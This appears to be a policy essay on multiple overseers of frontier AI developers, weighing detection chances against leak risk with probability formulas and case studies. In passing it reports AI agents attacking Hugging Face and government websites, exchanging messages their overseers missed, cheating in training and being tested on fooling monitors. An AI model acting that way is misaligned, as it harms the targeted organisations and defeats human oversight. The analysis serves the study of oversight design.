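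It would not have shortened the intrusion at Hugging Face, which was over by July 13. To prevent the intrusion, an overseer would have had to question the restart on July 7 and have the power to delay it. OpenAI's report would also have had to mention the messages between agents, which its own leaders had not recognized as important. A skilled reader might have seen the danger, but a regulator with a short summary of a software flaw probably would not have.

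The law might not have required such a report anyway. Küsters argues that the attack probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing done before a product reaches the market. The attack also may not have met California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

An overseer that hears from several developers could have told Irregular's other customers to check their settings once one customer had reported that a misconfigured test let a model reach the real internet. Anthropic's break-ins dated back to April, so an early warning might have prevented some of them, if somebody had noticed a problem by then. Similarly, if Anthropic knew about the first visa application in May, a report to the State Department could have led to checks before the other 19 in August. If it found all 20 together in the autumn, a second overseer would have had nothing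 to act on before then.

Outside oversight could have done little to shorten the delay in the Qwen case, because Cohere saw the attempted upload inside a sandbox. Whether it would have helped in the Meta and Australian cases is unclear without knowing when each company discovered what its model had done. The Australian government would have been the most useful second overseer in the Australian case, because it runs the websites and could have checked its own logs for the intrusion.

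## Whether more overseers means better detection

In the Hugging Face case, an overseer that heard from both companies might have connected their reports four days sooner. Further overseers would have helped only if they noticed things the others missed. Probability theory is a simple way to work out how much each one adds to detection.

### The detection formula

Suppose a developer has an undisclosed problem, such as a model that cheats in training, and an overseer with access to the company's records spots it with probability d. If n overseers look separately, all of them miss it with probability (1 − d)^n. The probability that at least one finds it is therefore:

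1 − (1 − d)^n

Nobody has measured d for overseers of AI companies, so the figures in these examples are invented. At d = 0.3, one overseer finds the problem 30% of the time, two find it 51% of the time and four 76%. Each additional overseer adds less than the one before, with the second adding 21 percentage points and the fourth about 10.

Jonathan Bendor, who studied duplication in government, explained the idea with a car that has two brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred, and a third circuit cuts the risk to one in a thousand. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the passage. The arithmetic works only if the circuits fail independently. Overseers often read the same documents and know about one another, which changes the results considerably:

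| Invented assumption | 1 overseer | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each detects the problem 30% of the time, independently | 30% | 51% | 76% | 94% |
| The same, but a shared blind spot hides the evidence from everyone 40% of the time | 18% | 31% | 46% | 57% |
| The same as the first row, but each added overseer makes all of them 15% less effective | 30% | 44% | 56% | 55% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm, if each overseer raises one 5% of the time | 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% |

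The last row matters because false alarms also do harm. If one review in ten concerns a real problem, an alarm is right 40% of the time with a lone overseer but only 31% of the time when any one of four can raise it. After several false alarms, a developer has an excuse to dismiss the next alarm, and an official who has ordered a costly halt over nothing may hesitate to order another.

Improving one overseer can also raise detection more than adding a second. Doubling one overseer's probability of detection, d, from 0.3 to 0.6 raises detection to 60%, compared with 51% for two independent overseers at 0.3.

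### Shared blind spots

If a shared blind spot hides the evidence from all n overseers with probability b, and each overseer otherwise has an independent chance d of finding the problem, the chance that at least one finds it is (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − d)^n]. With b at 40% and d at 30%, four overseers find the problem 46% of the time, and adding more cannot raise the rate above 60%.

Engineers call these common cause failures. In the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) explains that no amount of duplication can bring a system's failure rate below the rate of such failures. Common cause failures typically make up a tenth of all failures, and where they are significant, adding more than two or three identical units usually helps little. Jones recommends using parts with different technologies and makers, and not letting them share power, controls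 or a location.

The proportion of shared failures could well be higher for overseers of AI developers than for spacecraft parts, because a developer may have reasons to keep something from all of them. Even a cooperative developer can accidentally leave its overseers with the same gap, as OpenAI did when it gave METR and Redwood Research an incomplete set of transcripts. More reviewers working from that set would have had the same gap, so getting the records from another source or choosing them at random would have helped more.

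### Overseers who rely on one another

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure. One reason was what he called social shirking. Unlike spare engines, people and agencies may do less because they know they have backups.

If two overseers each halve their effort because the other exists, each detects the problem 15% of the time and together they detect it 28% of the time, slightly less often than one overseer working properly (30%). At d = 0.3, two overseers do worse than one only if each becomes at least 46% less effective.

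Sagan and Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, disagree mainly about how steeply effort falls as guards are added. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Under the detection formula, protection peaks at 84% with two guards, drops to 76% with four and reaches zero at six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed one assumption and had each added guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Protection then rose well above Sagan's peak and never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rose to nearly 100% and stayed there. Bunn considered multiplication more plausible because many sites around the world rely on large guard forces.

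Bunn also gave a reason why adding guards might increase effort. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and he expected a larger force to be more likely to fight. Similarly, a reviewer that worries about deterring future invitations, as METR and Redwood did, might be bolder if other reviewers could confirm its findings and bear some of the company's displeasure.

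However, Bunn warned that hiring in a hurry lowers standards, citing interviews that suggested this had happened at some nuclear plants after 2001. The signatories of the White House accord gave themselves only weeks to hire auditors in a field short of qualified people.

Bunn concluded that no public data showed which curve was right, and proposed collecting some from mock attacks. A regulator could run a similar test for AI by planting a known fault in a set of records. It could then compare how many reviewers find the fault when they believe they are working alone with how many find it when they know others are looking too.

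Some field evidence comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia that compared each project's official cost with an estimate by independent engineers. Raising the share of projects that the government audited from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Some villages also invited more residents to meetings where officials had to account for the money, and half of those villages handed out anonymous comment forms, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. Inviting more residents made little difference on average. It helped only where people had little chance to leave the monitoring to others and local elites had little control.

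Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed the experiment and found that involving residents had cut missing spending substantially in villages without an audit. In villages with an audit, the effect disappeared, and residents were less likely to attend the meetings, speak or raise problems. There is no sign, though, that adding residents as a second monitor made matters worse. This looks more like the flattening curves Bunn describes than the collapse Sagan describes.

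Large groups of professional reviewers can miss faults too, even though a professional has more at stake than a villager with a comment form. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspected that nobody caught the fault partly because so many people were checking. He offered no proof, and if the reviewers all worked from the same drawings, a shared blind spot would explain the failure equally well.

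Sagan had two other worries about backups. An extra component can itself cause the disaster, as when a spare aircraft engine catches fire and destroys the others. Boeing weighed this risk when it chose two engines for the 777 instead of three or more. A backup can also encourage people to take bigger risks. Before the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, managers at the company that made its rocket boosters wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second seal, but the cold had weakened both. A developer might similarly run a more dangerous test because it expects outside reviewers to notice if something goes wrong.

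Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Shirking wasted effort, and overconfidence alone did not reduce security. Security fell when each new guard brought another chance of infiltration and screening capacity stayed the same, and shirking made this worse. For AI overseers, the nearest equivalent to an infiltrator is a reviewer who leaks secrets or warns the suspects, so the number of overseers should not grow faster than the capacity to vet them.

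### Capture and collusion

An overseer may also find a problem and say nothing in exchange for benefits from the developer, such as money, future contracts or political favours. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled regulators who pursue their own interests and showed that splitting tasks and monitoring among several of them can protect against capture, because each has less freedom to do the firm favours. Competition between the regulators also makes it easier to write rules under which a secret deal isn't worth making.

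The result depends on the kind of deals the regulators offer. Laffont and Martimort assume "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. In a related model, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found that with two regulators instead of one, the firm profits less from knowing things its regulators don't, but the outcome is less efficient.

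Forethought mostly proposes giving several overseers the same information, which differs from splitting tasks among them. A developer that captures the only body examining internal deployment can hide the whole subject, but if two bodies see the same evidence, it must capture both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has a 20% chance of capturing any one overseer. Its chance of capturing two would be only 4% if their funding and appointments were unconnected. If both depended on the same official for their budgets, the chance could stay at 20%, because whoever controlled that official could silence both.

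### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest evidence on the value of auditor independence comes from the state of Gujarat in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit with pollution readings from three visits. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (under $500) for an audit, which was less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

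Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four features:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
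2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, taking the same measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

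Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it when they re-checked. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution when the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement wasn't due to the new system attracting more honest firms. Some cheating continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

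Under the old system in the study, auditors reported about 35% as many violations as the colleges found. Under the new one, they reported about 86% as many. The detection formula roughly implies that a plant would have needed four or five auditors of the old kind to match that, and only if they had failed independently. Their failures would have been correlated, because they would all have wanted to please the same customer.

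Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants). The fall was mostly in water pollution and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the average effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. The effect drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings, though they believe those readings were genuine.

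The pattern arose because plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant's pollution was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when it was more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four features as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they did not vary the bonus at random. They also warned that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

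The lesson applies only partly to AI. A pollution reading can be compared with a legal limit, and a second laboratory can test the same chimney a week later. An overseer could similarly re-run a capability test, or compare a sample of usage logs with what the developer reported. Nobody can re-measure a judgement such as how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so the closest substitute is a second expert opinion.

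### What independence requires

Overseers should be paid from a fund that the developer doesn't control, at a rate fixed in advance and high enough to cover the work. METR plans to use its own money for its work at Anthropic, which removes the fee but leaves METR dependent on Anthropic for access. OpenAI has not disclosed who pays its assessors. No single overseer should control the fund either, because it could then cut off the others.

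Appointment matters as much as payment, because a company that can dismiss its reviewer can look for a more lenient one. Assigning reviewers at random from a qualified pool would prevent this, though the pool is still very small. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as a reviewer of a frontier AI company surely would.

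Each overseer also needs some evidence of its own, which the developer did not select and the other overseers do not rely on. One could interview staff in private, another could run its own tests, and a government agency could collect reports from companies whose systems a model has attacked. The overseers would then be less likely to miss the same problems, even if they all read the same quarterly summary.

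Finally, somebody must have a duty to act on warnings. In Gujarat, accurate reports changed behaviour because the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. An AI overseer without such powers should at least have to pass its warnings to a body that has them, and that body should have to answer in writing by a fixed date. Naming the recipient also makes it harder for each overseer to assume that another is dealing with the problem.

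The Gujarat design suggests a way to limit free riding without giving up duplication. Each overseer could take the lead on one subject, such as misuse or internal deployment, and be publicly accountable for anything it missed there. The others would re-check a random sample of its work without notice. This would cost much less than four full reviews, and an overseer that had skipped the work or accepted a favour could never be sure of going undetected.

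### Whether overseers should pool their findings

The detection formula assumes that a single overseer can recognise the problem. Overseers who don't share their evidence could all miss a case like the Hugging Face attack, where each company held only part of it.

If overseers compare notes too early, one overseer's reassuring explanation can stop the others from looking. Overseers should therefore each write down their findings before exchanging them. They can often share conclusions without sharing the confidential files behind them.

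Overseers also need a rule for when to act. With the invented figures used earlier, if four overseers may act only when at least two of them raise the alarm independently, false alarms fall from 19% to about 1%, but detection falls from 76% to 35%, only slightly better than a lone overseer. A sensible compromise is to let any one overseer demand records and an explanation from the developer, but require a second overseer's agreement before stopping a training run. The second overseer would then have the evidence the first one obtained, so it should be more likely to spot a real problem than it was at the start.

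## How leak risk grows with each party given access

An overseer may leak what the developer shows it, so each new overseer raises the leak risk. This is the probability that, over a stated period such as a year, protected information reaches someone not cleared to have it. Anyone deciding how many overseers to inform has to compare the added risk with the improved chance of finding problems.

### What counts as a leak

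The harm from a leak depends on who receives the information. If an auditor's employee tells a newspaper that a model cheated in training, the developer is embarrassed and the public may benefit. If the employee sends the training records to a competitor, that company may save months of work. A hostile state could obtain the same records undetected.

Leak risk also depends on what is leaked. A fact, such as a test score, fits in a sentence. A method, such as a new way to train a model, may take one sentence or thousands of lines of code. Model weights are a very large file, but a thief with enough computers can use them at once. An overseer that receives only written reports can leak facts and perhaps methods, but not weights. Leak risk therefore needs a separate estimate for each combination of overseer, type of information and recipient. For example, a newspaper is probably far more likely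 to obtain a fact from a regulator than a hostile state is to obtain weights from the same regulator.

Oversight is meant to enable some disclosures that a developer would call leaks. For example, an employee who warns legislators that an executive is planning to seize power sends secret information outside the company, but to people who should have it. The calculations below exclude such reports.

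### The leak formula

Suppose party number i leaks a secret in a given year with probability p_i, and the parties leak independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is:

1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

The symbol ∏ means the terms for all parties are multiplied together. The formula has the same form as the detection formula, but with leaks in place of discoveries and a separate probability for each party.

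When one overseer is much more likely to leak than the others, that overseer accounts for most of the combined risk. For example, if three overseers had yearly leak risks of 1%, 1% and 15%, the chance of a leak in a given year would be 16.7%. Excluding one of the careful overseers would lower that only to 15.9%, while halving the risk at the careless one would lower it to 9.3%. A developer worried about leaks would therefore gain more from improving security at the weakest overseer than from cutting the number of overseers.

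The developer's own staff can also leak, and that risk exists before any overseer gets access. In the next example, also with invented figures, a developer shares two secrets with three overseers, one that thousands of employees already know and one that only a few people know. Each overseer has a 3% yearly risk of leaking.

| Secret | Risk from the developer alone, one year | With three overseers, one year | Added risk, one year | Risk over five years, without and with overseers |
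|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to thousands of staff | 20% | 27% | 7 points | 67% and 79% |
| Closely held | 2% | 11% | 9 points | 10% and 43% |

The relevant measure is how much leak risk the overseers add, rather than the total risk. The widely known secret has the higher total, but most of that risk exists whether or not the developer informs anyone outside. In the first year, the overseers add a similar number of percentage points in both cases. Over five years, they add 12 points for the widely known secret and 33 for the closely held one, because the widely known secret would probably have leaked anyway.

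Giving three cleared officials access to a secret raises the risk of a leak proportionally more when ten employees know it than when thousands do. The closely held secret would also usually do more damage if it leaked, which is why the developer restricted it. So a company has a weak argument for hiding a document from the officials if thousands of its engineers can read it, but a much better one for withholding something that only ten employees know.

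### Estimating leak rates from exposed secrets

Nobody has measured p for overseers of AI companies. The best-known attempt to estimate it for anyone comes from a paper about conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a large group could hide something like a faked moon landing. He assumed that a leak from any one member would expose the secret, and gave the probability of exposure within t years as:

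L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of people who know the secret, p is the chance that any one of them leaks it in a year, and φ is the expected number of leaks a year from the whole group.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals, on the assumption that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one came out:

| Case | People counted | Years before exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
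|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest rate, a group could have at most about 2,500 members to keep the risk of exposure below 5% for five years. For three overseers with 50 cleared people each, the formula gives a yearly leak risk of 0.06% to 3.5%. Even 3.5% is well below the 9% that results from three overseers with a 3% risk each, but the range is too wide to be very informative.

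The formula also wrongly implied that the chance of a secret having come out could fall as the people who knew it died. Five weeks later, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the risk year by year as the number of people changes. The total risk can then stop growing but never fall. His main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of people. For overseers, the correction means that ending a reviewer's access limits future risk but does not undo the risk already taken.

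The larger dispute is about the data. PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) include a complaint that the values Grimes put into the model were "completely unsupportable". Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) details the objections, which do not all support the same conclusion.

Grimes used only secrets that came out, since nobody can count those that didn't, and this probably makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. He conceded this might bias his estimate, but thought his other assumptions, such as counting entire institutions as insiders, more than made up for it. If only 300 people at the National Security Agency had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give a rate 100 times higher. Hagen also thinks the Tuskegee deception lasted 40 years, not 25, because officials misled the men from the start in 1932. Using 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate to about 2.6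 in a million.

A leak may also fail to cause a scandal. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, a technician at the telecoms company AT&T, described the NSA's access to the company's data in 2006, and that two NSA employees also raised the alarm before Edward Snowden did in 2013. Little happened until Snowden supplied documents. Grimes's model therefore estimates the chance of exposure, which is narrower than the chance that somebody talks. An overseer's employee could pass a training method to a competitor without causing any scandal.

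Hagen accepts that, all else equal, more people means more risk, but he argues that risk also depends on how well an organisation divides up its secrets and how professional its members are at keeping them. The formula still correctly shows that the number of cleared people matters more than the number of organisations, so two agencies with five readers each may be safer than one agency with 200.

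### Why spies differ from whistleblowers

In each of Grimes's cases, someone exposed conduct they thought was wrong. Most of what a frontier developer tells an overseer, such as how a more efficient training method works, would give an official little moral reason to publish it, so whistleblowing data may overstate the risk of an ordinary leak to the press.

The same data probably understate the risk of spying. Spies, unlike whistleblowers, look for people to bribe, deceive or hack, and they try to keep their leaks secret, so successful thefts may never be recorded. A foreign intelligence service could also steal files through an overseer's network without any employee's help, in which case the overseer's computer security would matter more than the number of people who can read the files.

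Spies also choose their targets. If a spy can make only one attempt and knows which party is weakest, the risk is the highest single p, not the combined figure. In the earlier example, three overseers at 3% would then add nothing to the risk for a secret that already has a 20% chance of leaking from the developer, and would raise the risk for the closely held secret only from 2% to 3%. If the spy can try every party, the risk for the closely held secret is 11% again. For a determined state, it is probably between 3% and 11%, and closer to 11% the more attempts the state can make.

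### Wartime secrets and cleared staff

A partner given access to a secret can become the source of a leak, as happened with the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he came to the United States in 1943 with the British scientific mission to the Manhattan Project. The Americans had relied on Britain's vetting of him. He later worked at Los Alamos and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950.

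Excluding the British would not have kept the bomb secret, however. Two Americans at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs's information was more valuable than Greenglass's, and Soviet scientists could compare what their different sources gave them. The British mission therefore added to the harm, but by less than the full value of what Fuchs gave away. It also brought scientists the project wanted, just as a second overseer might bring skills the first lacks.

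British codebreaking seems to be a better example of a large group keeping a secret. Roughly 10,000 people worked for the operation based at Bletchley Park by the end of the Second World War, yet most of the public did not learn until 1974 that Britain had read Germany's Enigma messages. At Grimes's lowest rate, 10,000 people would have had about a 69% chance of exposing the secret in the 29 years after the war, and at his highest rate, a 60% chance in the first year alone. Most staff knew only their own part of the work and believed in it, which may explain why the highest rate fits them so badly.

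John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decoded German messages to the Soviet Union during the Second World War. A foreign government can learn a secret decades before it appears in the newspapers, so the absence of press reports is poor evidence that overseers are secure.

Motives can also be more trivial. Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023, apparently to impress friends. He had clearance to maintain computer systems and did not need the intelligence for his work. His superiors had noticed him looking at the intelligence and told him to stop. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024. An overseer estimating its leak risk should therefore count its system administrators as well as the experts who read the files.

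### Thefts and leaks at AI companies

Most known cases in the industry involve people the companies had hired. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models. According to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, he founded an AI company in China while still working at Google. A jury convicted him, but the judge set aside the economic espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stood, and the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months. The thefts went on for a year, which suggests that the probability of a leak from Google itself was not small.

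In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports the allegation that he concealed it in toilet paper behind a television. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer noted that prosecutors had charged him only with breaking a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. OpenAI was already training staff to expect spies. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work.

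Companies also accuse one another's recruits of taking confidential information. OpenAI told a court in October that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). Apple denied OpenAI's accusation and said its own review had found no supporting evidence (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts*). Apple had previously made nearly identical claims against OpenAI. The dispute is about a device, but an employee could take a training method to a competitor in the same way.

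The case closest to outside oversight is the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the failures back to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that hackers had compromised. Other hackers used that weakness to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The stolen data helped a small group of AI enthusiasts guess where Anthropic kept Mythos online. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*, the group also relied on a person with permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for a third company.

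The group reportedly used Mythos only for simple tasks such as making websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The failure involved access to a model's capabilities, so it is weak evidence about the risk of sending a regulator a written report. It does show that giving a reviewer access can also create leak risk through the reviewer's suppliers, and even through companies with no direct connection to the review.

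None of these cases involved a leak by a government agency or safety auditor, but this is only weak reassurance because few such bodies have held developers' secrets for long.

### What RAND found about weights and methods

The research organisation RAND has studied how developers could protect their model weights and methods. Its 2024 report on weights identified 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a testing firm whose chief executive co-authored the report. In July 2026, RAND extended this work with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which describes 44 kinds of attack on algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper.

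Methods can be harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but methods also exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable are short. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as attention, a mechanism central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. An overseer who saw such an idea on a screen could remember it and pass it on without copying a file.

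The 20 experts consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in an organisation's own staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the least capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that risk generally rises with the number of employees or contractors who work with a method. These are expert judgements, not counts of actual thefts, and they give no value of p for the formula. They suggest that adding people is riskier when the secret is a compact idea than when it is a set of weights that those people never access.

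The strictest of RAND's five security levels, meant to stop the most capable states, would require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of this might need government help. A small nonprofit evaluator could hardly meet this standard in its own offices, so it has good reason to read the most sensitive material elsewhere.

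### Lowering the risk, and what it costs oversight

Reviewers can read sensitive files at the developer's premises, on machines that stay there, as METR and Redwood's researchers did when they tested OpenAI's monitoring. A thief who breaks into the overseer's network then finds no files, although reviewers can still remember what they read. However, the developer can see which files reviewers open and for how long. Reviewers may also be unable to use their own software, and they leave without proof of what the files contained. They could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to check later that the developer had not rewritten its records. The fingerprints would be useless to a thief.

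Compartments limit each person to part of a secret, and RAND's researchers treat them as the central principle for protecting methods. If three overseers each hold a whole file and each has a 3% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that it leaks is 8.7%. If each holds a different third, the risk for any given part is only 3%. But each part then has one reviewer instead of three. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting a problem, the chance of detecting it falls from 66% to 30%. All three could miss a problem that shows only when someone compares the parts, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Re-checking random samples of one another's parts would recover some of the lost detection while exposing only those samples to more people.

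A developer can give each recipient a slightly different copy, such as by changing a few words, so that a leaked passage identifies its source. This should deter people who might send documents to the press. It does little against spies, whose copies rarely become public. Marked copies may also frighten employees and reviewers who want to report wrongdoing, and company leaders under suspicion could use the marks to identify who reported them. A third party could hold the key that links each copy to its recipient and release it only to investigate a theft.

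Delay works for information that loses value quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. An overseer could wait until competitors had probably caught up to see how a model was trained. Delay is much worse for warnings. With a 90-day delay, an overseer would not have heard about the first notes between OpenAI's agents until a month after the attack on Hugging Face began.

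Overseers can also reduce the risk by deleting files quickly. If a file has a steady 3% chance of leaking each year, it has a 26% chance of leaking in ten years but less than a 1% chance in three months. Deletion doesn't help if someone has already stolen a copy, and it makes slow changes hard to see. After a disaster, an investigator would find little evidence of what a regulator knew three years earlier. Overseers could delete the technical details but keep their findings, the developer's assurances and the fingerprints.

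Finally, a developer or government can notify very few people. In extraordinary circumstances, US law lets the president limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The group's small size keeps the leak risk low, and including both parties makes it hard for a president to restrict the information to allies.

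If only a few overseers are given access, they may not understand what they hear or be able to act on it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the White House told only a handful of congressional leaders about a warrantless surveillance programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he felt unable to evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from the New York Times in December 2005. Members of a similar group for AI would each need at least one cleared technical adviser, and a way to raise objections with a court or a full committee without the president or the developer being able to block them.

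## Separating safety information from the means to build stronger models

The harm from a leak depends on what the overseer knew. If an official's notes record only that a model can break into banks, a thief who steals them learns of the danger but still can't build the model. If the notes also explain how the developer trained it, the thief may have a capability recipe, meaning information that would help someone else build a stronger model, such as training methods, data mixtures or code. Ideally, overseers would learn about a model's dangers without receiving the recipe. This is possible for much of what they need to know, but it is hard when the danger comes from the training itself.

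### What a report gives away

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form of the information. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer. Just showing that something is possible can make others more likely to achieve it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an especially potent idea, even one that is already public.

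A report on an AI model can reveal only that a result is possible, roughly how the developer achieved it, or exactly how. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model finds software flaws better than human experts do. A rival who saw this would know that the goal is within reach. If the report adds that the gain came from longer training on hacking exercises, the rival also knows where to spend its money. If the report includes the exercises and the code that scored them, the rival can start training. To judge whether the model is dangerous, the regulator mainly needs the result. It needs the exercises only if it wants to know whether they taught the model something bad.

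Bostrom warns that hiding an idea can also suggest its value to an adversary who notices the attempt. In METR's November report, Anthropic redacted what was driving its faster development. This kept the details from competitors but may have alerted them that there was something worth looking for.

Bostrom catalogued harms without trying to measure how common or serious they are or to weigh them against the benefits of openness. His categories help an overseer decide which parts of a report to handle carefully, but they aren't enough to decide whether a developer should write the report.

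### What developers could disclose, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that developers should disclose about internal models into four categories. For each, they look for a form of disclosure that keeps most of the benefit and removes most of the risk. For now, companies would decide what to publish and what to share in confidence.

| Category | Example | Benefit | Risk | Who would receive it |
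|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Share of computing that goes to running internal models | Signals how fast AI is taking over AI research | Reveals strategy; may push rivals to speed up | Public: a summary or normalised figure. Auditors or regulators: the raw numbers |
| Usage | How long models work without human steering | Indicates how large an internal accident could be | Reveals how the company organises its research; invites criticism | Public: broad kinds of task, such as coding. Auditors and other trusted reviewers: the detail |
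| Safety mitigations | Whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors | Shows whether safeguards hold up; outsiders may spot weaknesses | Shows attackers, or a misaligned model, where the gaps are | Public: a redacted account. Auditors: full documents, sent securely |
| Governance | Who may use internal models, and under what restrictions | Helps outsiders judge whether a few insiders hold too much control | Embarrasses a company with weak rules | Public: general policies. Auditors and regulators: details of access and past audits |

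Governance information contains almost nothing that could help a rival train a model. Charnock and colleagues worry instead that a developer forced to publish its findings may stop examining itself closely, and that competitors may use its weak rules to excuse their own. They suggest that reviewers could agree to keep the findings confidential. That seems reasonable if reviewers find a badly kept log, but not if they find evidence that two executives can use the strongest model without leaving a record.

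Information about safety mitigations mostly helps attackers rather than rival developers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish safeguards, which catch violations, from alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour during training. They think describing alignment practices generally reveals no specific weaknesses. However, such descriptions can also help others build more capable models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, grew partly out of alignment research and also made chatbots much more useful. A company's description of its alignment practices could therefore help competitors without helping attackers.

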